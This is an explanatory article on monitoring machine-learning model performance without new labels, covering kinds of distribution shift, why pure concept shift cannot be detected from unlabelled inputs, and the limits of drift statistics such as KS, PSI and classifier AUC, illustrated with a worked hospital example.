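# Monitoring a model's performance without new labels: what unlabelled data can and cannot show

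## Performance, missing labels and three kinds of distribution shift

Performance monitoring means checking whether a machine-learning model still predicts well once it is in use. A model that classifies scans, loan applications or card payments learns from past cases whose correct answers are on record, and its developers measure its error on such cases before they release it. That measurement may no longer be accurate if conditions change after release, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a lender enters a new market or fraudsters adapt. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) defines monitoring as interpreting metrics from a running system to detect failures, diagnose their causes, judge their impact and choose a correction. Unlike testing, which happens at set moments before release, monitoring runs continuously on live data.

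The obvious way to monitor a model is to compare its predictions with the correct answers, called labels, and count the mistakes, but labels are often unavailable. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) divides monitoring into the stages before and after labels arrive. In the first stage, a team sees only the model's inputs and outputs, so the usual performance measures are hard and often impossible to compute. Once the labels arrive, the team can calculate these measures normally.

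The source data are the labelled cases that developers used to train and validate the model. The target data are the new cases it receives after deployment, which here have no labels. The target error is the model's true error rate on the target data, and target accuracy is one minus that rate. A label-free monitor is any procedure that assesses current performance using only labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

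### Why the labels are missing

Some outcomes take time to happen or to come to light. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this interval the blind period and notes that it can last months or years in clinical settings. Regulated firms also need time to validate any change to a model. Together, the two delays can mean that six months or more pass between first suspecting a problem and confirming it.

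Other labels exist only if somebody pays a specialist to read the biopsy or go through the file, and few organisations will fund that for every case a model handles. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a cheaper substitute, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports and the hospital compares these with its imaging model's output. The extracted diagnoses also contain errors, so a mismatch may come from either the diagnosis or the imaging model.

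Waiting for labels and paying for them both fail when the outcome depends on the decision. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) explains that the credit-scoring literature calls this problem reject inference. The paper focuses on training, where refused applicants are missing from the next model's data. Their absence also makes performance harder to measure, because the lender can count the bad loans it made but not the good customers it turned away. A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If a doctor treats a patient because of the model's warning and the patient stays well, the warning may look like a false alarm in the record.

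The problem is common in practice. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. Fifteen report labels that arrive late, never arrive, exist only for selected cases, or have been changed by corrective action. Eight address part of the problem.

### What the error rate depends on

Suppose a hospital uses a model whose only input is whether a scan shows a certain sign, and the model predicts disease whenever the sign is present. The hospital has confirmed diagnoses for 1,000 past patients.

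| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Sign absent | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The model is wrong about the 100 healthy patients with the sign and the 50 ill patients without it, so its error is 15%. Next month 1,000 new patients come in, and 760 show the sign. None of their diagnoses have come back yet. Has the error risen?

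To see what an answer would require, write X for the input (sign present or absent), Y for the label (disease or not) and f for the model. Let P stand for probabilities in the source data and Q for probabilities in the target data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write the error as an integral of the model's mistakes over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, meaning the frequency of every combination of the two. If one groups the combinations by input, the integral becomes an average:

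target error = sum over all inputs x of Q(x) × Q(Y ≠ f(x) | x)

In words: for each kind of input, take how often it arrives, multiply by the chance that the model is wrong about it, and add up the results. On the hospital's past patients this gives 0.55 × 100/550 + 0.45 × 50/450, or 0.10 + 0.05, which is the 15% again. For the new patients it gives

target error = 0.76 × a + 0.24 × b

where a is the share of patients with the sign who turn out to be healthy, and b is the share of patients without it who turn out to be ill. Among past patients a was about 18% and b about 11%.

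The target error therefore depends on which inputs arrive and on how labels follow from them. The hospital can read 0.76 and 0.24 off the new scans, but it has observed nothing about a and b in the new month. The model's outputs do not help, at least not directly, because predictions and confidence scores are computed from the scans and so contain no further information about the new patients' diagnoses. Any label-free monitor that reports the new error must get a and b, or something equivalent, from the old data and an assumption.

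An overall error rate is also a coarse measure. It gives a missed disease and a false alarm the same weight. Leest and colleagues point out that failures are often concentrated in one small region of the inputs, where the overall rate does not show them.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

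The first version combines how often the sign appears with the chance of disease in patients with and without it. The second combines how common the disease is with the chance of the sign in ill and in healthy patients. Both hold for any data. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between source and target and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of labels given inputs does not: P(X) ≠ Q(X), but P(Y|X) = Q(Y|X). Suppose a neighbouring clinic starts sending the hospital patients because of what their scans show. More patients now have the sign, but 9 in every 11 patients who have it are still ill.

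Label shift changes the frequencies of the labels but not the distribution of inputs given each label: P(Y) ≠ Q(Y) and P(X|Y) = Q(X|Y). In an outbreak, for example, more people would have the disease, but 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy would still show the sign.

Concept shift is a change in the distribution of labels given inputs, so that P(Y|X) ≠ Q(Y|X). If the new scanner makes some harmless tissue look like the sign, a patient whose scan shows the sign is less likely to be ill than the old records suggest.

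Any of these stories could produce 760 signs in 1,000 scans.

The definitions overlap. In particular, label shift is nearly always a concept shift as well, because it changes the distribution of labels given inputs. Suppose the share of ill patients rises from 50% to 60%, while the sign stays as common as before among the ill and among the healthy. Of 1,000 patients, 540 are then ill with the sign and 80 are healthy with it, so 87% of those with the sign are ill, up from 82%. This is a very restricted sort of concept shift, since the new frequency of the disease alone determines the entire change.

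Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the shifts by cause and effect. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, with card fraud as their example, and label shift for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. On that view, the hospital should consider label shift. Causal direction is a sensible guide to which shift is likely, but it seems too strict as a rule, because the clinic that refers patients based on their scans creates covariate shift in a medical problem too.

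These shifts can also occur together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a combination that arises when label shift and covariate shift follow one another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, say that P(X) and P(Y|X) change together in many real applications. Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012) had judged such combinations rarer than single shifts and impossible to solve at the time.

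These names matter to monitoring because the first two definitions each contain an equality that lets a team carry something over from the source data, while concept shift by itself provides none. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* and *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) both hold that without any assumption about how source and target relate, it isn't feasible to meaningfully predict the target labels, or even their frequencies.

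Terminology varies, so readers have to check what each author means. Label shift is also called prior probability shift or target shift, and concept shift is also called real concept drift, conditional shift or Y|X shift. The most confusing term is "concept drift", which Lu and colleagues use for any change in the joint distribution, including pure covariate shift, while Leest and colleagues use it only for a change in P(Y|X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues prefer "concept shift" and, for problems where the input determines the label, also require P(X) to stay fixed. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of drift detectors that track performance, notes that new terms kept appearing after Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardise the vocabulary in 2012.

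Whether a monitor can detect concept drift without labels depends on how the term is defined. If it includes changes in the inputs, a claim to detect it is modest. If it means a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same, no label-free monitor can detect it, as *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, states.

### Detecting change, detecting harm and measuring it

Monitoring for drift can mean detecting that the data have changed, detecting that performance has fallen, or estimating how far it has fallen.

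The hospital can already detect the shift without labels. The share of patients with the sign has risen from 55% to 76%, and with 1,000 patients in each group that difference is about ten standard errors, far too large to be chance. To detect a fall in performance, the hospital has to establish that the target error now exceeds 15%, or whatever limit it has set. To estimate the fall, it needs a figure and some idea of how far off that figure might be. Even a reliable alarm for lost performance would go off at an error of either 16% or 40%, so the hospital still wouldn't know whether it had time to retrain the model or should switch it off immediately.

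Leest and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They class drift detection as verification, which checks whether the conditions assumed in development still hold, and performance monitoring as validation, which checks the results. Performance estimation stands in for monitoring when labels are late or missing. Their example is an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users drop suddenly and set off a drift alert, but an engineer cannot tell the cause from the alert alone. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the feature, in which case an engineer has to repair the pipeline.

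### Current practice

Most monitoring tools do the first job. In the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, the most commonly monitored properties are operational performance (response times, error messages, cost), feature drift (a change in the distribution of the inputs), safety, and prediction drift (a change in the distribution of the model's outputs). Accuracy against actual outcomes is also monitored fairly often. Concept drift, which the review defines as a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, comes last, with two of the 94 sources. Naveed and colleagues warn that prediction drift can be seen without labels but does not establish that performance has fallen.

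Usually, a team picks a reference dataset, software computes a distance between the reference and the current data, and an alert goes out when the distance passes a threshold. Detection and alerting are largely automatic, but people still have to set up the monitor and work out what an alert means. How well these alerts track real losses in performance is mostly undocumented. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or an approach, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine provide evidence from live production.

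*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review by much the same team, covered 136 studies and excluded large language models. Nearly half of the studies monitor without labels. According to the review, practitioners use data drift and "label drift" as proxies for performance because labels are so often unavailable. The review applies the term "label drift" to the model's predictions in one place and to the true labels in another. Some of the methods it lists for concept drift track the error rate and so need labels. Others compare old and new data without labels, and these can detect a change in P(Y|X) only when something visible in the data changes too.

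## Why concept shift leaves no trace in unlabelled data

If the relation between inputs and labels changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same, no label-free monitor can detect the change. Two situations can match in everything such a monitor has to work with and still differ in the model's error. This limit is mathematical, so better software will not remove it.

### Two versions of one month

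The hospital's monitor has the 1,000 old records, the new patients' scans and anything that can be calculated from the two, including the output of a second model trained on the old records, but it has no diagnoses for the new patients.

Suppose the new month's scans look like the old month's, with the sign present in 550 of 1,000 rather than the 760 considered earlier. If nothing has changed, 450 of the 550 patients with the sign are ill. Suppose instead that a new guideline has narrowed the definition of the disease, so that only 250 of the 550 meet it. The model still predicts disease for all 550, so it is now wrong about 300 of them. It also misses 50 ill patients without the sign, as before, which brings the total to 350 mistakes, an error rate of 35%.

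| Version of the month | Sign present | of whom ill | Sign absent | of whom ill | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 550 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 15% |
| Narrower definition | 550 | 250 | 450 | 50 | 35% |
| Best case for the model | 550 | 550 | 450 | 0 | 0% |
| Worst case for the model | 550 | 0 | 450 | 450 | 100% |

The monitor receives the same data in every row. The sign appears in 55% of scans, and the model predicts disease 550 times. If the model gives each of those predictions a confidence of 82%, it does so whether or not the guideline has changed. The last two rows show the lowest and highest possible error rates, and any rate between them can result from some division of ill and healthy patients between the two groups. The hospital therefore can't rule out any error rate from its scans unless it assumes some limit on how labels depend on inputs.

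The same argument holds for any input, not just a simple yes or no, because fixing P(X) places no constraint on P(Y|X). If the hospital uses a full image instead of one sign, there are many more possible inputs, but each has its own unknown chance of disease.

Changed definitions are the clearest real cases, because a committee can change what a label means without changing the scans it applies to. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples, such as a factory judging the same components against a new tolerance, or biologists splitting one species into two. In one of the paper's test tasks, class A first contains birds with a red wing, and after the revision it also contains birds with a striped breast. The photographs stay the same. Concept shift can also occur without a new definition. Mougan Navarro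 gives the example of a city-centre flat whose price fell during the pandemic although the flat itself had not changed.

### The proof

Lamaakal and colleagues turn the comparison into a theorem. Call the two versions of the month H₀, in which the old relation holds, and H₁, in which it has changed. Target inputs follow the same distribution Q(X) in both. If n patients arrive independently, the probability of any particular batch of scans x₁, …, xₙ is

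Q(x₁) × Q(x₂) × … × Q(xₙ)

under H₀, and exactly the same under H₁. The two hypotheses disagree only about labels, and labels do not appear in the formula because nobody has observed them. Lamaakal and colleagues give their observer nothing but the unlabelled images. Adding the old labelled records makes no difference, since the hospital collected them before the month began and they are the same in either version.

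Now take any rule for raising an alarm. Let φ(x₁, …, xₙ) be the probability that the rule raises one on a given batch. For an ordinary rule φ is always 0 or 1, and for a rule with some randomness in it φ can lie in between. The rule's overall alarm rate is the average of φ over all possible batches, each weighted by its probability. Those probabilities are equal under H₀ and H₁, so the averages are equal too:

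E₁[φ] = E₀[φ]

The left-hand side is the power of the test, the chance that it raises an alarm when the relation has changed. The right-hand side is its false-alarm rate. A monitor tuned to go off in 5% of normal months will therefore also go off in 5% of the months when the error is 35%. The hospital can make it more sensitive, but a version that catches half of the bad months will also raise an alarm in half of the good ones. The equality holds for every sample size n.

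Lamaakal and colleagues state the result as the error of a guess. If H₀ and H₁ are equally likely beforehand, an observer who uses the rule to decide between them is wrong with probability

½ E[φ] + ½ (1 − E[φ]) = ½

which is no better than tossing a coin. If one hypothesis is more likely from the start, the best strategy is to name that one every time and ignore the scans. Someone who gives a change in the guideline a 10% chance will then be wrong 10% of the time, and no analysis of the scans can lower that figure.

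The patients don't have to arrive independently either. Lamaakal and colleagues point out that the proof requires only that the whole sequence of unlabelled observations has the same probability law under both hypotheses. So a monitor gains nothing by tracking the order of the scans or how they vary from week to week, provided those patterns are also the same under both.

### Experiments with concept shift alone

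Mougan Navarro built a synthetic case with a numeric label. Each input is a pair of independent values, X₁ and X₂, from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The old label is X₁²·X₂ plus noise, and the new label is X₁·X₂² plus noise, so the two features swap roles. Ignoring noise, the label for the input (2, 1) drops from 4 to 2.

Because X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution, swapping them also leaves the overall distribution of the labels unchanged. Mougan Navarro took 50,000 samples of each kind and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check for a difference between two distributions, which found no difference in the inputs or the labels. But a model that had learned the old rule perfectly would do much worse under the new one. Leaving noise aside, its mean squared error would rise from 0 to 8. Since the labels have a variance of 16, the model would then explain only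 half of the variation in them, instead of all of it.

In one respect, the shift in the synthetic case is harder to detect than the hospital's. The narrower definition cuts the number of ill patients from 500 to 300, so a hospital that learned the monthly total would notice that something was wrong. In the synthetic case, even the complete set of new labels would look normal unless someone could match each label to its input.

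Mougan Navarro did find a difference in feature attributions, which measure how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. Attributions from the first model and from a second model trained on the new labels had clearly different distributions, although the two models' predictions did not. Because training the second model required the new labels, Mougan Navarro presents attributions as a way to recognise concept shift after new labels arrive, not before.

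Other researchers have injected concept shift into existing datasets to see how monitoring tools respond. *When to Trust a PFN* evaluates CALD, a detector that uses only the inputs, by AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates shifted from unshifted data. On nine of ten datasets, concept shift at full strength left the AUROC within 0.03 of its value with no shift, while the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports on a set of stand-ins for performance in two application domains. Under pure concept shift, all of them stayed exactly the same in every time window.

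A result of exactly zero follows from the design of the experiment. If a researcher changes the labels but not the inputs, the monitor processes the same file twice and has to return the same numbers. These tests therefore add little evidence to the proof, but they do confirm that the software works correctly. They also show that a model can lose nearly all of its accuracy without any change in the monitor's output. How often deployed models meet this pure kind of concept shift has to be measured separately.

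### From detecting a change to estimating the error

The hospital also can't get even a rough estimate of the current error from unlabelled data. An estimator would give the same answer in both versions of the month because the data are identical, but the correct answers are 15% and 35%. Any estimate will therefore be at least 10 points off in one of them. If the best and worst cases from the table are also possible, any estimate will be at least 50 points off in one case. Keeping the largest possible miss to 50 points would require reporting 50% every month, which would be useless to the hospital.

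*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when estimation is possible. A quantity is identifiable if the observable distributions and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Proposition 1 of the paper assumes that the source distribution P(X, Y) and the distribution of target inputs Q(X) are known exactly, so the result does not depend on sample size. For arbitrary classifiers, the target accuracy is identifiable if and only if Q(Y|X), the relation between inputs and labels in the target data, is identifiable.

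One direction is easy, because Q(X) and Q(Y|X) together give the error of any classifier.

For the other direction, suppose that two different relations, Q₁(Y|X) and Q₂(Y|X), are both compatible with everything known. Garg and colleagues then construct a classifier whose error differs between them. Wherever disease is more likely under Q₁ than under Q₂, the classifier predicts "healthy". Wherever disease is less likely under Q₁, it predicts "ill". At every input where the two relations disagree, this classifier does worse under Q₁, so the differences cannot cancel, and the total gap in error is

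sum over all inputs x of Q(x) × |Q₁(ill | x) − Q₂(ill | x)|

which is greater than zero. In the hospital's case the relations disagree only about patients with the sign, 450/550 of whom are ill in one version and 250/550 in the other. The gap is 0.55 × 200/550, or 20 points. The hospital's own model makes the opposite prediction for those patients, so it does worse under the narrower definition instead, but the gap is the same size.

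The proposition covers arbitrary classifiers, and its proof uses a classifier built to expose the difference between two particular relations. Less knowledge may be enough to estimate the error of a single given model, because that error is an average over all inputs, and changes for some inputs can offset changes for others. Suppose 150 of the patients with the sign are healthy, up from 100, and none of the patients without it are ill, down from 50. The relation between sign and disease has changed for both groups, but the hospital's model is still wrong about 150 patients in 1,000.

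How much we need to know about the labels to work out a model's error depends on the model. Say the hospital learns from an insurer that exactly 500 of this month's 1,000 patients are ill, but not which ones. A crude model that predicts disease for everybody then has an error of 50%, but the error of the hospital's actual model could be anything from 5% to 95%. If k of the ill patients have the sign, the model raises 550 − k false alarms and misses 500 − k cases, which makes 1,050 − 2k mistakes, and k can be anything from 50 to 500.

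An estimator can rely on an assumption about how one particular model behaves on the target data, for example that its average confidence equals its accuracy. Such an assumption determines the model's accuracy without determining Q(Y|X), but unlabelled data cannot confirm it. The hospital's model could have an average confidence of 85% in both versions of the month but be right 85% of the time in one and 65% in the other.

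Garg and colleagues conclude, as a corollary, that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift without assumptions about the classifier. They show, for instance, that the same data can imply one error rate under covariate shift and another under label shift, and they accept that their own estimator, ATC, must fail on some shifts. I think the corollary is the more useful result for a team choosing a tool, because it means every label-free estimate rests on an assumption about the shift or the model, whether or not the vendor states it.

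### Earlier results about training

Garg and colleagues also describe their result as showing that finding a model's accuracy on the target data is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible predictor for that data, since Q(Y|X) determines both. This may be surprising, because training a model might seem much harder than grading an existing one. The result also connects monitoring to older work on domain adaptation, which aims to train a good model for the target data from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

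Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that researchers hoped would make training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data succeed. The assumptions are that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, that some classifier in the chosen family has a low error on both, and that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same (covariate shift). They proved that if either of the first two is missing, the other two do not guarantee success.

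*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) sets out theorems showing that, for any training method and any number of source and target cases, there are distributions that satisfy the remaining assumptions but on which the method fails. Some way of labelling the inputs gives its classifier an error of at least 50%, at least half of the time.

An example from the survey shows that a classifier can fail on inputs that look like the source data, even under covariate shift. Points are spaced equally along a line and numbered in order. The odd-numbered points are the source data, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target data, all with label 1. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each set, so by that measure the inputs look alike. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both sets and so none has changed its label.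 Yet a classifier that has learned the source data and predicts 0 everywhere is wrong about every target point. The example violates overlap, the condition that every kind of input in the target data also occurs in the source data. Ruling out concept shift is therefore not enough to make the old labels informative about the new cases.

Ben David and colleagues also studied reweighting, which gives more weight to the source cases that resemble the target inputs. They found pairs of tasks that cannot be told apart using the available data, where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other. The available data therefore cannot show whether reweighting will help, which is the same problem the hospital had with its alarm.

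Another popular approach trains a neural network to produce internal features whose distribution is the same for source and target inputs, in the hope that a classifier built on them will also work on the target data. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but the classifier can still fail on the target data. A monitor that compares such features before and after deployment can likewise miss a high error, because the features may still match perfectly.

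Unlabelled target data can still be useful. Redko and colleagues describe a 2012 theorem that uses three points in a row, with label 1 at both ends and label 0 in the middle. A classifier that makes one straight cut can separate the middle from either end but not from both. The target data contain the middle and just one of the ends, and only target inputs can show which one, however much labelled source data is available. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also prove that unlabelled target data can help, and in some settings can replace much of the labelled source data, although the total number of cases required may grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In all of these results, unlabelled data help by showing which inputs arrive, while the labels still have to come from the source data and an assumption that connects source to target.

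### Possible ways round the result

Many people who build drift detectors would object that concept shift rarely happens without a change in the inputs. A new scanner or a new kind of fraud that alters the relation between inputs and labels will usually alter the inputs too, and much of the field relies on this. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticises earlier detectors for reacting to any change in the data, whether or not it affects the classifier, and proposes a method to track changes in P(Y|X) "vicariously", without labels. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), unsupervised detectors assume that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together.

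The objection is partly right. When the inputs and the way labels depend on them change together, H₀ and H₁ predict different inputs, so the proof no longer applies and a monitor's power can exceed its false-alarm rate. But the monitor detects only the change in the inputs. Inferring that the labels now depend on the inputs differently requires an assumption about how the two changes are linked, and that assumption must come from outside the new data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes one reasonable way to get it, in which a company uses the results of many past drift checks with labels to train a detector that works without labels. Such a detector is reliable only to the extent that the next drift resembles the earlier ones.

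The problem of estimation remains even when the inputs visibly change. In the month with 760 signs, most of those patients could be ill or few of them could be, and the scans fit both possibilities equally well.

Confidence scores, feature attributions, a network's internal activations and the disagreement between several models provide no evidence about the new month beyond what is in the raw inputs. Like the predictions, they are all computed from the inputs by models that were fixed before the month began, so their distribution stays the same whenever the distribution of the inputs does.

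These quantities can still make a change in the inputs easier to notice, which may be why they seem to add information. In another of Mougan Navarro's experiments, the correlation between two features rose from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. Tests on each feature separately did not detect the change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The model depended on the product of the two features, and tests on its attributions clearly detected the change. A test on both features together could also have found it, because the correlation was in the inputs.

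More unlabelled data do not narrow the range of possible error rates either. With 1,000 new scans, the hospital knows the share of patients with the sign to within about 3 percentage points. With a million, it would know the share to within 0.1 points, but the error rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point in general terms, that extra unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but give no information about which of the compatible labelling rules produced the data.

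The remaining suggestion, to use complaints, corrections and outcomes that come to light later, does work because it gives the monitor information about the new labels. A customer who disputes a payment has supplied a label, and so has a patient who returns with the disease after the model predicted none. Even a few labels can make a large difference if the hospital chooses the cases at random. Suppose it obtains diagnoses for ten patients with the sign and raises an alarm if at least four are healthy. The alarm goes off about 9% of the time if nothing has changed and about 89% of the time under the narrower definition. An alarm based on the scans alone must go off equally often in both cases.

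Complaints are not a random sample of the model's mistakes. Ill patients whom the model missed may come back, but a healthy patient treated for a disease they don't have may never find out. The narrower definition adds 200 mistakes of the second type, so the hospital could receive few complaints even as the error rose from 15% to 35%.

Late labels are limited in a different way because they describe the past. In the framework of *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, a system receives the current inputs at each step, along with the labels for inputs from d steps earlier. Those labels can reveal a change that had already happened by then. For anything more recent, the system has only inputs, so the argument about two versions of the month applies to the whole interval. In the paper's experiments on keeping a model up to date, which took 1,060 GPU-days, more computing power alone did not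 make up for the delay.

Written definitions can also provide information about labels without any labelled cases. Lamaakal and colleagues stress that their theorem covers only what an observer can learn from the unlabelled images, and their system also receives the old and new written definitions of each category. Hospital staff who read the new guideline know that some diagnoses will change, but they still need to check some of the 550 patients to find out how many are affected. This is why Lamaakal and colleagues combine the revised definitions with a small number of newly labelled images.

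## Why a change in the inputs is not a measure of lost performance

The drift alarms in most monitoring software can be very sensitive, but they are based on a distance that measures only change in the inputs. When that distance is large, the model's error may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, and the error can more than double while the distance stays at zero.

### Three common statistics

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test examines one feature at a time. At each value of the feature, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new cases, and it takes the largest gap between them. The hospital's only feature has two values, so the gap is 0.76 − 0.55, or 0.21. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups came from the same distribution. With 1,000 patients in each group, any gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level.

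A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. With a million records on each side, a move from 55% to 55.2% would be statistically significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that the large samples common in credit scoring cast doubt on p-values, but that the rules of thumb banks use instead are hard to justify statistically.

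Those rules belong mainly to the population stability index (PSI), which has become something of an industry standard in credit scoring. An analyst divides a feature into bins and works out the share of old cases, q, and of new cases, p, in each bin:

PSI = sum over all bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is 0 when the shares are identical and has no upper limit. It is measured in nats, a unit of information that means little to people who manage loans. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the usual interpretation: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 a small change, and one above 0.25 a substantial change. For the hospital, the sum is 0.21 × ln(0.76/0.55) − 0.21 × ln(0.24/0.45), which is 0.20. The hospital's rise therefore counts as a small change even though it cannot be chance, because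 PSI measures the size of a change, while a p-value measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed.

The cut-offs are also less reliable than they look. In one simulation from the same paper, a shifted attribute had an average PSI above 0.25, but in 27.5% of the simulated datasets its PSI was below 0.25, and an analyst would have called the change small.

The third method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new. An engineer marks the old cases 0 and the new cases 1, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. The test gives an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen new case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen old one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Since the classifier uses every feature at once, it can pick up changes in how features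 combine. For the hospital, the best possible classifier gives patients with the sign a higher score, and its AUC is 0.605.

### The same alarm with different errors

None of these formulas contains a label. The table applies them to four possible months at the hospital.

| Month | Sign present | KS gap | PSI | AUC | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More signs, mostly from ill patients | 760 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.605 | 8% |
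| More signs, many from healthy patients | 760 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.605 | 32% |
| Fewer signs, old relation unchanged | 340 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.605 | 13.5% |
| Narrower definition of the disease | 550 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 35% |

In the first month, 700 of the 760 patients with the sign are ill, and in the second only 460 are. In both months, 20 of the 240 patients without the sign are ill. The error falls by 7 points in the first month and rises by 17 in the second, but the alarms are identical. In the third month, more patients lack the sign, and they are easier cases, since the model is wrong about 11% of them and 18% of patients with the sign. The inputs have changed about as much as before, but the model does slightly better. The last month is the pure concept shift from the previous section, and no alarm goes off.

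Irrelevant features cause false alarms too. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a model on three features, although the target depended only on the first two, and then added 1 to the third feature in the test data. With 50,000 samples, the KS test detected a clear change in the inputs, but the model's predictions and performance stayed the same. A monitor that checks hundreds of features separately will flag many changes like this one. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) adds that a shift in a feature the model does use can also be harmless, if the cases are far from the decision boundary and on the correct side of it.

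Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit scorecard that treats more than two recent enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, so everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. They class this as unstable measurement rather than a real change in the customers. It is also a concept shift, since people with three enquiries are now safer than people with three used to be, and the scorecard will overstate their risk. A stability index would rise in this case, but it would also rise if riskier people had started to apply, and du Pisanie and colleagues accept that such an index cannot separate the two causes.

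The index can miss a loss of performance, as in the paper's example of a scorecard for collecting overdue debts. Inflation or higher interest rates can make customers less able to pay before any of the attributes on the scorecard change. The index then shows a stable population while the predictions are getting worse.

### Alarms when nothing has changed

An input alarm can also go off when the inputs are stable. Singh (2026) tested this in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* using Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 people. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same data, so every alarm was false.

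A PSI alarm set at 0.2 went off on all 30 days when the batches held 50 people, on 29 days with 100 people and on about 12 days with 150. With 200 people it went off on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it almost never went off. Chance variation in small batches explains most of this. With 50 people spread over ten bins, chance alone gives a feature an average PSI of about 0.18, so a monitor checking 14 features will nearly always find one above 0.2.

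The KS test averaged less than half a day of false alarms at every batch size. This result is harder to trust, because a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30 for a single continuous feature, and more often across 14 features. The tables also list the same counts with and without a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold to allow for many tests, although the text reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

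Singh also made people's recorded ages drift by 5 to 20 years. The KS test detected up to 90% of the days with drift. A classifier with an alarm level of 0.6 produced few false alarms on batches of 100 or more, but it caught at most 46% of the days with drift. Frequent false alarms lead engineers to ignore the monitor or switch it off, which is known as alarm fatigue. But Singh counts an alarm as false only if the data have not changed, so a monitor with a perfect score could still raise an alarm for every harmless change.

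### Counting cases near the decision boundary

Several researchers have tried to reduce alarms about harmless changes by taking the deployed model into account. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* proposes MD3, which tracks margin density, the share of inputs that fall where the classifier is uncertain. For a support vector machine, this region is the margin, the band on either side of the boundary between the two classes. For other models, MD3 trains an ensemble on random subsets of the features and counts a case as uncertain if the ensemble's probabilities for the two classes differ by 0.5 or less.

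The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on labelled data, and use cross-validation to find its normal margin density, its normal accuracy and how much each varies.
2. For each new input, record 1 if it falls in the margin and 0 if it doesn't, and update a moving average.
3. Raise an alarm if the average moves more than two standard deviations from normal, in either direction.
4. Ask for the labels of the next batch of cases.
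5. Retrain the model if its accuracy on that batch has dropped by more than two standard deviations. Otherwise, treat the alarm as false.

The alarm needs no labels, but the decision to retrain does.

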